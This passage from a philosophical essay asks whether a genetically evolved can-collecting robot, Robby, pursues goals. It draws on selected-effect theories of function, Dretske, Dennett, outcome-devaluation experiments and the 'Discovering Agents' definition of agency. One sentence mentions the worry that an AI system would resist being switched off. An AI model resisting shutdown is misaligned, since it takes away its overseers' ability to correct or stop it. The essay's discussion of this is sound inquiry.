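Millikan accepts this consequence in a more startling case. She imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of the reader that forms by accident from drifting matter. The thing in its chest pumps blood but does not have the function of pumping blood. She compares the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In the real world, she argues, nothing nearly as complex as the double has ever existed without the right sort of history. Complex organization is therefore a reliable sign of purpose, as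 red litmus paper is of acid, but it is not what makes something purposeful. She adds that her argument does not rest entirely on the improbability of such accidents.

This kind of accident is common for single digits. Every string in the first generation is random, so about one in seven (29 out of 200) will have a 5 at position 2. The digit makes those robots pick up a lone can, just as it does in generation 1,000. On Millikan's theory, it has no function in the first generation and acquires one when a string breeds because of it and its child copies the digit. This doesn't contradict her claim about real-world accidents, which concerns complicated things, but it does show that knowing a digit has a function is little help in predicting what the robot will do next.

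Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, concedes that selected functions lack the relevant causal power but holds that they still help explain how complex systems work. In Robby's case, an observer could at least use them to decide which results count as the table working properly.

If a programmer instead types the same table, choosing each digit deliberately, the entries have derived functions, which come from the programmer's intentions. Cummins can agree that a digit's function explains why it is there, as with the sundial, though he notes that a designer only has to believe a part will work to include it in an artifact.

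The same digit can then have a purpose in one table but not in the other. The programmer may have put a 0 at position 25 in case somebody moved the walls, while in the evolved table the 0 is a leftover. Or the programmer may have meant to type 5 at position 32 and typed 3 by mistake, in which case the 3 has a purpose only in the evolved table.

### Which digits get the credit

Because the genetic algorithm scores only whole strings, poor digits can spread along with good ones. Suppose the string in which the 3 at position 32 began to spread also had a 6 ("move at random") at position 34, which sets the robot's action when it stands against the west wall with a can to its south. Moving at random there wastes time. But the algorithm cuts each parent at one of 242 places, and only two lie between these positions. If all cuts are equally likely, only about one mating in 120 separates the two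 digits, so the 6 can spread widely before a mutation or a lucky cut removes it.

Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) provides the standard distinction for such cases. He describes a toy in which balls fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. There was selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness. Likewise, there was selection of the 6 at position 34 and selection for the 3 at position 32. The 6 spread despite what it did, so it has no selected-effect function.

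Jerry Fodor is less sure that a theory of selection can make this distinction. In his London Review of Books essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, he notes that individual creatures live, reproduce and die, while the theory is meant to explain how traits evolve. The usual answer is that fit creatures are selected for the traits that make them fit, but this requires some fact about which traits those are.

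We can establish that fact fairly directly for Robby by changing one digit in the strings of the relevant generation, leaving everything else as it was, and running them again. If the score drops, the original digit was helping the strings breed. The method is limited because digits work together, as those at positions 32 and 10 do in the marker trick. Changing either one spoils the trick, so each would get full credit for the same points. It may be more accurate to assign the function to the combination.

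A gene can also spread by biasing its own inheritance, which Robby's digits cannot do. Buller discusses the segregation distorter, a gene that disrupts the formation of sperm. In a male with one copy, 95–99% of functional sperm carry the gene. A male with two copies is sterile or dies before he can breed. The gene survives because it disrupts sperm formation, so a simple version of the selected-effect theory makes disruption its function, but biologists do not talk that way. Mitchell's algorithm cuts and copies all strings by the same rules, and a digit can improve its own odds only by raising the score.

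### Cans, or whatever looks like one

In the rooms where Robby evolved, the sensor registered "can" when there was a can and at no other time. It is therefore unclear whether the algorithm selected the 5 at position 2 for picking up cans or for picking up whatever sets the sensor to "can". The difference matters if a room contains a bottle that sets off the sensor but that the robot cannot lift. When the robot bends down for the bottle, it makes a mistake under the first description but does what it should under the second.

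Philosophers usually discuss this problem using frogs, which snap at flies and also at small dark pellets. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* summarize Millikan's answer as the claim that a representation gets its content from how a system uses it, not from how the system produces it. Robby uses the sensor's signal to trigger bending down, which earned 10 points if there was a can and lost a point if there was none, whatever the sensor registered. The digit was therefore copied because of cans, which rules out "whatever sets the sensor" as the signal's content.

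That answer is good but incomplete. In the simulator, every can was also a thing that vanishes when the robot bends down and a thing worth 10 points. Because these properties always coincided, the history of selection cannot show which of them the entry was selected for.

Daniel Dennett thinks there is often nothing further to find out. His essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where a quarter-balboa puts it into the same internal state as a quarter, because the machine cannot distinguish the two coins. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been an error in the United States, but it is correct in Panama once people use the machine for that coin. Nothing inside the machine determines whether accepting the coin is an error, and Dennett holds that the same is true of frogs and people.

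In the bottle case, all the descriptions predict that the robot will bend down. They differ only on whether that is a mistake.

### Does selection explain why this robot has its rules?

The functions described so far belong to digits. If the robot itself has a goal because of its ancestry, that ancestry should at least explain something about this particular robot, but Sober denies that it does.

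Sober compares natural selection to an admission test for a classroom that takes only pupils who can read at third-grade level. The test explains why the room contains only such readers, but not why any one pupil, say Sam, can read that well. Sam learned from his parents or an earlier teacher. Similarly, Sober thinks selection explains which individuals a population contains, whereas inheritance and development explain why each of them has its traits. On this view, selection explains why most strings in generation 1,000 have a 3 at position 32, but a particular string has a 3 there because it copied one from a parent. Cummins's remark about trimming the set makes much the same point.

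Neander replied to Sober in papers from 1988 and 1995, arguing that his classroom example leaves out how selection accumulates. Selection affects which parents there are, and so which new combinations of traits are likely to arise. A late string has the 3 together with the digits that make it useful because earlier selection had filled the population with strings that already had most of those digits.

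Arthur (2026), who says he favours Neander's side, calculates the size of this effect for a simplified search in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. The target has L characters, and each guess at one character has a probability p of being right. Getting them all right at once takes 1/p<sup>L</sup> attempts on average. If the searcher can keep each correct character and go on to the next, the average is at most L/p. For a 23-letter sentence at one guess per second, the first method takes about 10<sup>25</sup> years and the second about 10 minutes.

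If all 200,000 strings in Mitchell's run had been random, they could be expected to include one with six particular digits right, but probably not one with seven. Arthur's method of keeping correct digits would get all 128 usable positions right in fewer than 900 guesses. This comparison makes the genetic algorithm look better than it is, because the algorithm has no target string and cannot tell which digits are correct. But it does show that selection alone could not have produced the final strategy. Selecting repeatedly from the original 200 strings would only have found the best of them, which scored −81.

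Sober accepts that cumulative selection is how complex adaptations arise. This is consistent with his claim about individuals, because he can say that selection explains why a string with those digits exists without explaining why *this* string has them. With different parents, a different string would have existed in its place. This argument assumes that an individual could not have had a different origin, a view philosophers call origin essentialism.

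In *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (2012), Jonathan Birch finds it surprising that what a biological theory can explain should depend on such metaphysics. He attributes the problem to a faulty test of relevance, which asks whether the same individual would have lacked the trait if selection had not occurred.

What selection can explain about Robby depends on what counts as the individual. If a string *is* its sequence of digits, it could not have had a 5 at position 32, and there is nothing for selection to explain. If the individual is the 117th slot in the computer's memory in generation 1,000, it could have contained any digits, and past selection affected which ones it got. Nothing about the robot favours either choice. Cheng argues in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* that the two sides of the dispute want different things explained, either the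 whole fact that an individual has a trait or one particular contrast within that fact. Cheng considers both questions legitimate, but thinks Sober's view fails as a universal claim because of symbiosis, gene transfer between organisms and selection at the level of genes.

Neander seems to be right that past selection is part of the answer to the ordinary question of why this robot walks west off a can. But that is far from showing that the robot is pursuing a goal. People blink at a puff of air because blinking protected their ancestors' eyes, yet hardly anyone would say that they are pursuing the goal of eye protection.

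### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is an attempt to say what more it would take. His argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Some internal states indicate conditions in the world, because under normal circumstances they occur only when the condition holds. Robby's "can" reading is one.
2. It isn't enough for such a state to cause a movement. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, and the word she is singing has a meaning, but the meaning has nothing to do with the shattering. For an agent to act for a reason, what its internal state means must help explain why the state causes the movement.
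3. Learning can bring this about. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. An internal state that indicates the light gradually gains control over pressing, and it does so because it indicates the light.
4. The state now has the job of indicating the light, and it can fail at that job. Dretske treats it as a belief. He treats the state that makes food rewarding to the rat as a desire. Together they give the rat its own reason to press.
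5. An instinct is different. The animal is born with the connection already in place, and would have it whatever its own internal states indicated. Ancestors whose states indicated the right thing left more descendants, but that is a fact about the ancestors.

Robby's behavior is instinctive rather than learned. Its table was complete before its first session, so no reading it has taken has changed how it responds.

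The last step relies on Sober's view, so Neander's reply gives some reason to doubt it. If past selection helps explain why an individual has its traits, then what the ancestors' states indicated helps explain why this robot bends down. Dretske can grant this and still say that those states were the ancestors', while a reason should be the agent's own. He then need not settle whether selection explains an individual's traits, as long as one accepts that an agent's own past has special importance.

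Millikan does not accept it. Her notion of function is meant to cover instincts, learned behaviour and conscious intentions in exactly the same sense. Her theory must still explain how a belief or desire that nobody has had before can get its content from a history. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* lists this problem among the challenges for views of this type. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that derived functions solve it. If evolution gave the rat a mechanism for learning useful habits, a habit the rat acquired this morning inherits a function from that mechanism.

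### Training a single network

A small change to the search method would be enough to put Robby near Dretske's line. The search could keep one robot instead of 200 strings, change one of its digits at random, run 100 sessions, and keep the change if the average score has not fallen. After many rounds, the robot would collect cans fairly well. It would be the same individual throughout, and its rules would have changed because of what it did, which sounds like learning.

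But suppose the experimenter builds a new robot for each altered string and scraps the loser. The digits and scores are the same, but the process now sounds like selection. Arthur makes this point about lottery tickets, where the search is the same whether someone copies the good numbers onto a new ticket or erases the bad ones on the old ticket. He argues that cumulative selection needs features that vary randomly, states that differ in how long they persist, and variation slow enough not to destroy earlier gains, but does not need a population or reproduction. He includes neural networks among his examples, and allows that "learning" might be a suitable name for the process where there is no population.

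People who train a neural network usually keep one network and repeatedly adjust the strengths of its connections. The common methods calculate which small adjustments should improve the score, so the variation is less blind than in Arthur's lottery. In such a network, an internal state that correlates with the presence of a can may come to control the gripper because of that correlation. This is the process in Dretske's third step, so the trained network belongs with the rat as far as the belief half of his account is concerned.

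The claim about desire is more doubtful. Food strengthens the rat's habit by affecting something inside the rat. In training, however, a program outside the network usually computes the score and adjusts the network, just as Mitchell's simulator adds up points that Robby cannot sense. Some methods train part of the agent to predict its future score. This makes the agent more like the rat, but a prediction of reward is not obviously a desire for it.

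Copying raises another difficulty for the view that reasons require a learning history of one's own. After training, people often fix a network's connection strengths and run it on many machines. The copies have learned nothing themselves, so on this view the original acts for reasons and the copies don't, although they behave identically. Millikan's theory avoids the difficulty because it treats copying as the way functions are passed on. The case counts against giving so much weight to the distinction between an individual's past and its ancestors' past, at least for agents that people can duplicate at will.

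### Derived and original purposes

A simpler answer is that only Mitchell had a goal. She wanted a robot that collects cans, wrote a scoring rule to get one, and could have stopped the program at any time. Scott Alexander takes this view of his blue-minimizing robot when he assigns the goal to its builders. The philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of the general principle, which is that machines and written words have only derived meaning, given to them by people, while human minds have original meaning of their own.

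Dennett tries to undermine this principle with a story. A man who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century plans to hibernate in a capsule for 400 years. To keep the capsule safe, he builds a robot to carry it around, find energy and avoid danger. Since he cannot foresee what the robot will meet, he has to design it to make its own plans, which may drift away from what he would have wanted. According to Searle's principle, all the robot's goals derive from those of the man asleep inside it.

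Dennett then points out that people are in the robot's position. Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. If coming from a design process that served something else's interests makes a purpose merely derived, human purposes are derived too. Natural selection has no mind to hold the original purposes. Dennett concludes that no purposes are original in Searle's sense. He thinks they all come from processes like selection and are no less real for it.

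The argument shows that an agent can have goals even if it has a designer, or something that acts like one, but not that every product of selection has them. The hibernation robot makes plans and revises them over centuries, whereas Robby looks up a digit. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey, who evolves robots, takes a position in between. He thinks Darwinian evolution shows "how a 'want' can be derived from an 'is'", because it produces organisms with needs and with behaviour that tends to satisfy them. For him, words like "goal" and "desire" apply naturally to living creatures that have survival as a primary goal, and he would extend them to artificial ones only with caution. Robby has no needs of this kind. It doesn't get energy from cans, and a session lasts the full 200 actions even if Robby collects none.

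Mitchell's aims also do not account for every purpose that the selected-effect theory does. She wanted the robot to collect cans and had not thought of it leaving some on the floor as markers. Someone who believes that all the purposes are hers could say that she wanted whatever would score well, which includes this trick even though she did not know of it. This is roughly Millikan's second condition: Mitchell made a device for producing good strings, and the strings derive a function from it. But the digit at position 32 also meets the copying condition, regardless of Mitchell's aims, since it exists because of what earlier copies did. The two sources of purpose usually agree, but they can differ when a scoring rule rewards something its author did not intend.

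A shepherd who breeds from the best herding dogs for many generations has an aim and selects as deliberately as Mitchell did. People still credit a sheepdog with a goal of its own when it circles round to head off a stray. They do so because of how the dog behaves when the sheep do something unexpected, and they would do so without knowing whether a shepherd or a wild ancestry produced that behaviour.

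## Behavioural tests for pursuing a goal

People credit a sheepdog with a goal because it changes course when the sheep do. Several scientists and philosophers have tried to turn this judgement into a test that an observer could apply by watching an agent's behaviour, without examining its internal workings or origin.

### Signals from the goal

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the best-known early attempt at a behavioural test for pursuing a goal. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. It considers only what goes into an object and what comes out.

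Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They deny that this makes every machine purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands do not move towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does, and they call its purpose intrinsic.

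The torpedo works by negative feedback. Signals from the target indicate how far off course it is, and it steers to reduce the error. Suppose that each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error *e*:

next e = (1 − k) × e

If *k* is a half, the error halves each time. If *k* is greater than 2, each correction overshoots by more than the previous error, so the torpedo swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this failure to the tremor of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

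"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. It also classifies a snake's strike as purposeful, even though the strike is too fast for the snake to correct. The two statements are compatible only if a signal from the prey before the strike is enough to meet the feedback requirement.

Robby uses some feedback. If Robby is moving east towards a can and someone slides the can one square further, Robby senses it again and follows it. Rosenblueth and colleagues put the amoeba at this level because it follows a source without anticipating where the source will go, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

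But Robby can sense no farther than one square away. It can't detect how many cans are left in the room, so it has no error to reduce if its goal is supposed to be a clear room. The feedback test supports the much smaller goal of reaching and picking up a can already in range.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers paid less attention to signals and more to the overall pattern of behaviour. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff looked for cases in which behaviour and surroundings vary together so that the result stays the same. For example, an anti-aircraft gun's aim and the plane's later position both depend on where the plane was a moment earlier, and they match closely enough for the shell to hit. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite emphasized the range of circumstances in which a system would still reach its goal.

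The philosopher Ernest Nagel used two terms that are now standard, which Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to things that threaten to keep it from that state. For example, a mammal's blood stays about 90% water. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

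McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that persistence and plasticity arise when a smaller thing moves within a larger field that directs it loosely. A ship that steers by compass, for example, moves within the Earth's magnetic field, which is still there after a wave pushes the ship off course. The ship must also be free enough to stray. McShea therefore expects persistence and plasticity at intermediate levels, where local freedom and direction from above are in balance.

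Robby's wall-following fits this description fairly well. If Robby is pushed a few squares into an empty part of the room, it goes east until it reaches a wall, then resumes its circuit, following a path largely determined by the wall.

### Robby in other rooms

Plasticity and persistence suggest experiments on Robby, and the table makes it possible to work out roughly what would happen without running them.

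The robot remains competent if it starts in the middle of the room instead of the north-west corner, because it collects any can in range or heads east until it finds one. Enlarging the room to 20 by 20 squares should not confuse it either. Any open rectangular room at least three squares long and three wide presents the same 128 situations as Mitchell's, and selection has worked on the strategy's entries for all of them. The robot should therefore keep collecting at something like its usual rate, although no robot could clear 200 cans in 200 actions.

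The next test is to drop a new can while the robot is circling an otherwise empty room. The robot will pick up a can that lands on or right beside its route, but it will probably never find one that lands in the middle of the room. Its persistence therefore depends heavily on where the disturbance happens.

In an east–west corridor one square wide, every square has walls to both the north and the south, which never happens in Mitchell's rooms. The robot would need 16 entries there, 8 for the middle and 4 for each end. Selection never tested any of these idle entries, even though the corridor looks like an easier task than a large room.

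If the robot starts at the west end with no can in its square, only "move east" or "move at random" will get it out of that square. If the digit is a random leftover, the robot has a five in seven chance of spending the whole session there. Three of the seven digits would make it hit a wall 200 times, for a score of −1,000.

An observer who had seen Robby only in open rooms would have no reason to expect this. The large room looks like a big change but presents no new situations, whereas every situation in the corridor is new. Tests of plasticity can therefore make a table seem more adaptable than it is if the experimenter happens to choose changes that its entries already cover.

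### The marble in the bowl

The tests may also be too easy to pass. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point, and rolls back if someone pushes it away. Its behaviour is both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks lying at the bottom is its goal. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

A defender could accept that marbles have goals. Nagel himself objected that the term would then apply to almost every process and so be superfluous. A defender could instead say that a state is a goal if people take an interest in it. Bedau replies that undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and that caring about where a marble ends up does not give the marble a goal.

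Nagel responded that the marble is too simple to count as pursuing a goal. He added a requirement that the variables governing a system's behaviour be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the value of another. Bedau tries several versions of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each.

- If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity.
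- If the two variables must both be forces that restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies.
- If those forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles no longer qualify, since each responds only to the water in the blood.

Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must result from the system's own structure. A steam engine's governor corrects the engine's speed only while the two are connected. If someone disconnects the governor, no law of nature links its position to the engine's speed. But Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl also depends on the bowl's structure, because it stops returning to the bottom once someone slices off the sides.

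He concludes that the trouble comes from trying to define goals without mentioning value. This would make Robby's case harder, since a clear room does the robot no good. Someone who wants to leave value out can reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that a marble has very little of it. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why adding a magnet to a pendulum seems to make no difference.

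### When there is no can

The feedback account has a different difficulty: it defines a goal by its relation to another object and requires signals from that object, but the object may be absent. A cat may wait at a mousehole when there is no mouse. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object. Robby likewise seems to be searching when it is in a room without cans, where it follows the wall until its 200 actions run out.

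One reply is to describe what the agent would do. The cat would pounce if a mouse came out, and Robby would pick up a can if someone dropped one in its path. Braithwaite's range of circumstances allows this, because it can include hypothetical ones. The weakness is that the cat would also drink cream if someone put down a saucer, even though it isn't waiting for cream.

A second reply is that the cat waits because waiting at holes has led to mice before. This identifies the mouse as the goal, but it relies on the cat's history, so we are no longer judging the behaviour alone. One could also say that the cat has a mouse in mind, but that is a claim about its internal state.

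The first reply is good enough for Robby. Robby has no competing activity, such as drinking cream, and we can find out what it would do about a can by looking up an entry in its strategy table.

### Actions and habits

Psychologists who study learning test for goal-directed action by changing the value of an outcome while leaving the way to reach it unchanged. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome (Perez and Dickinson, 2019, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*). A habit is a response that a situation triggers because of past rewards. An observer can't tell the two apart while the outcome remains desirable.

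Outcome devaluation is meant to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. The experimenter makes the outcome worthless to the animal, then tests, before any retraining, whether the animal stops acting to get it. Adams and Dickinson (1981) did this with rats in two experiments, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food, either sugar pellets or grain pellets. They also received the other type free, whatever they did. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session.
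2. With the lever out of the way, the experimenters gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by making them ill after they ate it. For the experimental group it was the food they had earned by pressing. For the control group it was the free food.
3. The lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The experimenters counted the presses.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so illness can't explain the difference. Pressing brought no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that it led to a food they disliked. They must have combined something they had learned about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. They still pressed sometimes, which the experimenters suspected was habit.

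Earlier experiments of this kind had all failed. Perez and Dickinson attribute this to the way those rats had earned their food. The earlier studies used interval schedules, on which food becomes available again only after some time has passed, as nectar does in a flower. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing food. If that chance is *n* and the rat presses *B* times a minute, it earns on average

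Y = n × B

pellets a minute, so pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, pressing faster soon makes no difference. In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules for the chance of food per press, and again only the ratio-trained rats pressed less after devaluation. Perez and Dickinson think that rats learn what the lever does by experiencing a correlation between how fast they press and how much they get.

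Thrailkill, Michaud and Bouton note that goal-directed behaviour can become a habit after extended practice. A rat may therefore press a lever at first to get food and later out of habit, even though the lever still delivers the same food.

Suppose the simulator devalues Robby's cans by subtracting 10 points for each one he collects instead of adding 10. Robby still follows the finished strategy table, so he keeps collecting cans and his usual score of 483 becomes about −483, whereas a robot that stood still would score 0.

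That comparison isn't quite fair, because the rats learned that the food was bad by falling ill, whereas Robby has no sensor for points. People also keep collecting coins if nobody tells them that the coins are fake. A fair test would first give the robot some experience with the bad cans, but no experience changes its table. So by the psychologists' standard, Robby acts only from habit, as does any robot with a fixed table and no sensor for the change in reward.

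A devaluation test only tests one proposed outcome. The result shows that Robby isn't pursuing points, but it doesn't rule out that its goal is to collect cans, since it still collects them. Similarly, a rat that kept pressing a lever might simply like pressing it.

### Two tic-tac-toe players

The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes a similar comparison in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), using two tic-tac-toe programs that play exactly the same moves. One uses a procedure called minimax, which works out where each possible move would lead if both sides played their best, then chooses the best move. The other looks up its move in a large table.

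If the winning condition is reversed, so that a player who gets three in a row loses, the minimax player applies the new rules and is still unbeatable. The table player makes its old moves and loses to almost anyone. Shah says that the minimax player looks as if it is trying to win and the table player does not. He doubts that doing whatever a table dictates should count as a goal, though one could insist that the table player is trying to do that.

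Shah proposes that an agent is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve a particular goal. He is interested in arguments about dangerous AI. People who worry that an AI system would resist being switched off are making this kind of prediction about a situation the system has not encountered.

The contrast is sound, but it is partly due to what each player can perceive. The minimax player receives the rules as well as the board. Suppose Robby had another sensor indicating whether a can was worth 10 points or −10. Its table would grow from 243 entries to 486. A genetic algorithm that scored robots in both kinds of session would presumably produce one that collected cans only when they were worth 10 points. This robot would pass the devaluation test even though it contained only a lookup table.

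It would fail again if the experimenter changed the scoring in a third way, for instance by rewarding only cans next to a wall, but the minimax player can handle any winning condition that can be stated in its rules. No finite list of tests can distinguish a search from a sufficiently large table, but the table has to grow as tests are added, and some process has to fill in the new entries.

A commenter on Shah's post observed that creating the table may itself involve goal-directed behaviour. The reply was that some goal does pick out this table from all the possible ones, but the goal need not be inside the system.

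### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would switch to another strategy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize its profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

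Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it goes left, 0.3. Suppose the experimenter changes *q* to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

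The mouse needs a chance to learn, so the experimenter makes the change on every trial, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and compares its new strategy with the old one. A change on a single trial would not show whether the mouse adapts, because the mouse could not have known about it.

Further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to how slippery the ice is, because its position was only a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues call the cheese a utility because the mouse adapts to changes in how it gets cheese even when the cheese has no further effects. They also check that the mouse stops adapting when its choice has no effect on anything, since otherwise its strategy might be changing for some unrelated reason.

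The definition excludes the marble, which would still roll downhill if the bowl were turned upside down, even though that would take it away from the centre. It also excludes many of the systems that Nagel and the cyberneticists wanted to include. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it is not an agent under the definition.

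For Robby, the simplest change is to swap two of its motors, so that "move west" takes it east and "move east" takes it west. If the robot starts in an open part of the room with a single can to its west, its entry is "move west", so it steps east, away from the can. Now it senses nothing, and its entry for that is "move east", which takes it back to where it started. It shuttles between these two squares for the rest of the session. A person steering a toy car with reversed controls would make the same mistake at first but then learn to correct for it.

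The finished table fails this test. That is better evidence about the goal of collecting cans than the change in scoring was, because the cans are still there and the robot could reach all of them with a different table.

The table together with a rerun of the genetic algorithm passes both tests. If the motors are swapped, the new run will on average produce robots exactly as good as the old ones. The algorithm treats all seven digits alike when it generates, cuts and mutates strings, so the swap only exchanges the 2s and 3s in the strings that do well. If collecting a can instead loses the robot 10 points, the algorithm should soon find strings that leave cans alone, since even in Mitchell's original run the best strategy of generation 10 scored 0 by mostly standing still.

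The genetic algorithm adapts very slowly, with one run taking 20 million cleaning sessions. The result also varies from run to run, so an experimenter would have to compare many runs, for instance by counting how often position 2 ends up as "pick up". Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents if agents always choose an optimal strategy. A genetic algorithm does not always do this, so the proof doesn't strictly cover Robby, though the verdict seems clear enough.

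They reach the same conclusion about their own cases. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a strategy according to the rewards it earns. This training process is an agent, but the strategy it produces is generally not one once training has stopped. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

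If adaptation is the test, the goal of collecting cans belongs to the larger system of algorithm and robot. This reasonably explains why the table is so well suited to cans, but it is an odd account of what the robot is doing now, because Mitchell could have saved the winning string and deleted the algorithm. Nothing would then remain to correct the robot as it shuttled between its two squares, and the larger system would exist only as a fact about what the algorithm would have produced in different rooms.

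### Which variables to include

The verdict also depends on what the experimenter decides to measure, as Kenton and colleagues show with the blueprint for a thermometer. If a model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, then choosing the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are its aim. If the model leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer itself counts as the decision, because people would have produced a different one if they had measured temperature on a different scale. If it leaves out only the readings, the aim is a particular kind of thermometer.

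The same choices are available when modelling Robby. One model could contain the table (with the algorithm behind it), the number of cans collected and the score. If every robot got the same score however many cans it collected, new runs of the algorithm would no longer adapt to whether bending down removes a can. The score is therefore the utility in this model, and the cans are a means to it. If the model leaves out the score, the cans become the utility.

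The model could also include Mitchell's scoring rule. She would presumably have written a different rule if this one had produced robots that did nothing interesting. In that case, the rule is her decision, and her aim is to give her readers a good example. If the model covers only sessions with the finished table, it contains no agent.

This does not make the answer arbitrary, because experiments can settle it once people agree on the variables. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that matter to the question and that someone could measure and change. For an office manager who bought Robby to collect cans and has no access to the genetic algorithm, the strategy table is fixed. The manager therefore can't count on Robby to adjust if its motors are wired wrongly.

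## The goal as the shortest or most predictive description

An office manager who cannot change Robby's table may still want to predict what the robot will do. One way is to take what Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. In the definition Stuart Armstrong quotes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, the observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett thinks the success of such predictions is what entitles an observer to say that something has a goal.

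If there is a single can to Robby's west, the robot ought to believe a can is there, ought to want it, and so ought to go west, which it does. This prediction requires no claim about what is inside the robot.

Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, from which an observer predicts behaviour using the laws of physics and the object's construction. The physical stance is better for a thrown stone. As Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*, saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the parabola directly. The physical stance is also better for a marble in a bowl, because the goal of lying at the bottom predicts where the marble ends up but not how it rolls back and forth on the way.

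### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses six pictures of 900 dots each to answer the worry that a goal is just a useful fiction if it is only an aid to prediction. Each picture began as the same row of black squares with white gaps. A program then flipped some of the dots at random, from 1% in the cleanest picture to 50% in the noisiest.

Someone who wants to send a picture to a friend can list every dot, which takes 900 bits. She can also write "black squares with white gaps" and add a list of the dots that are wrong. If the share of flipped dots is q, the list of errors takes about

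900 × [−q log<sub>2</sub> q − (1 − q) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − q)]

bits. That is 73 bits at 1%, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% it is the full 900, so mentioning the squares saves nothing. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. People choose which patterns to look for, but they cannot choose whether a description is shorter.

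His other example is the Game of Life, a grid in which a simple rule determines whether each cell is on or off at each step. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, which could play chess. An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to every cell repeatedly, or by working out the best move. The rule fully determines what the computer does, as Robby's table does for Robby, but predicting the move from the chess description takes far less work.

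For an agent, the data are its moves. A goal is real to the extent that the goal plus its exceptions is shorter than a list of the moves. This helps address Scott Alexander's complaint about overfitted goals, because every correction lengthens the description. A goal is overfitted once it and its corrections are together no shorter than the rules they replace.

### Goals as short programs

Michele Campolo, who writes about AI safety, states the idea in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million 9s has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 2<sup>k</sup> has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. No method can calculate the complexity of every string,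 so in practice people use upper bounds.

Campolo represents a strategy as a string π and considers K(π | D), the length of the shortest program that prints π given a file D describing the environment. For a typical lookup table, this length grows in proportion to the number of situations, because the program must list each entry separately.

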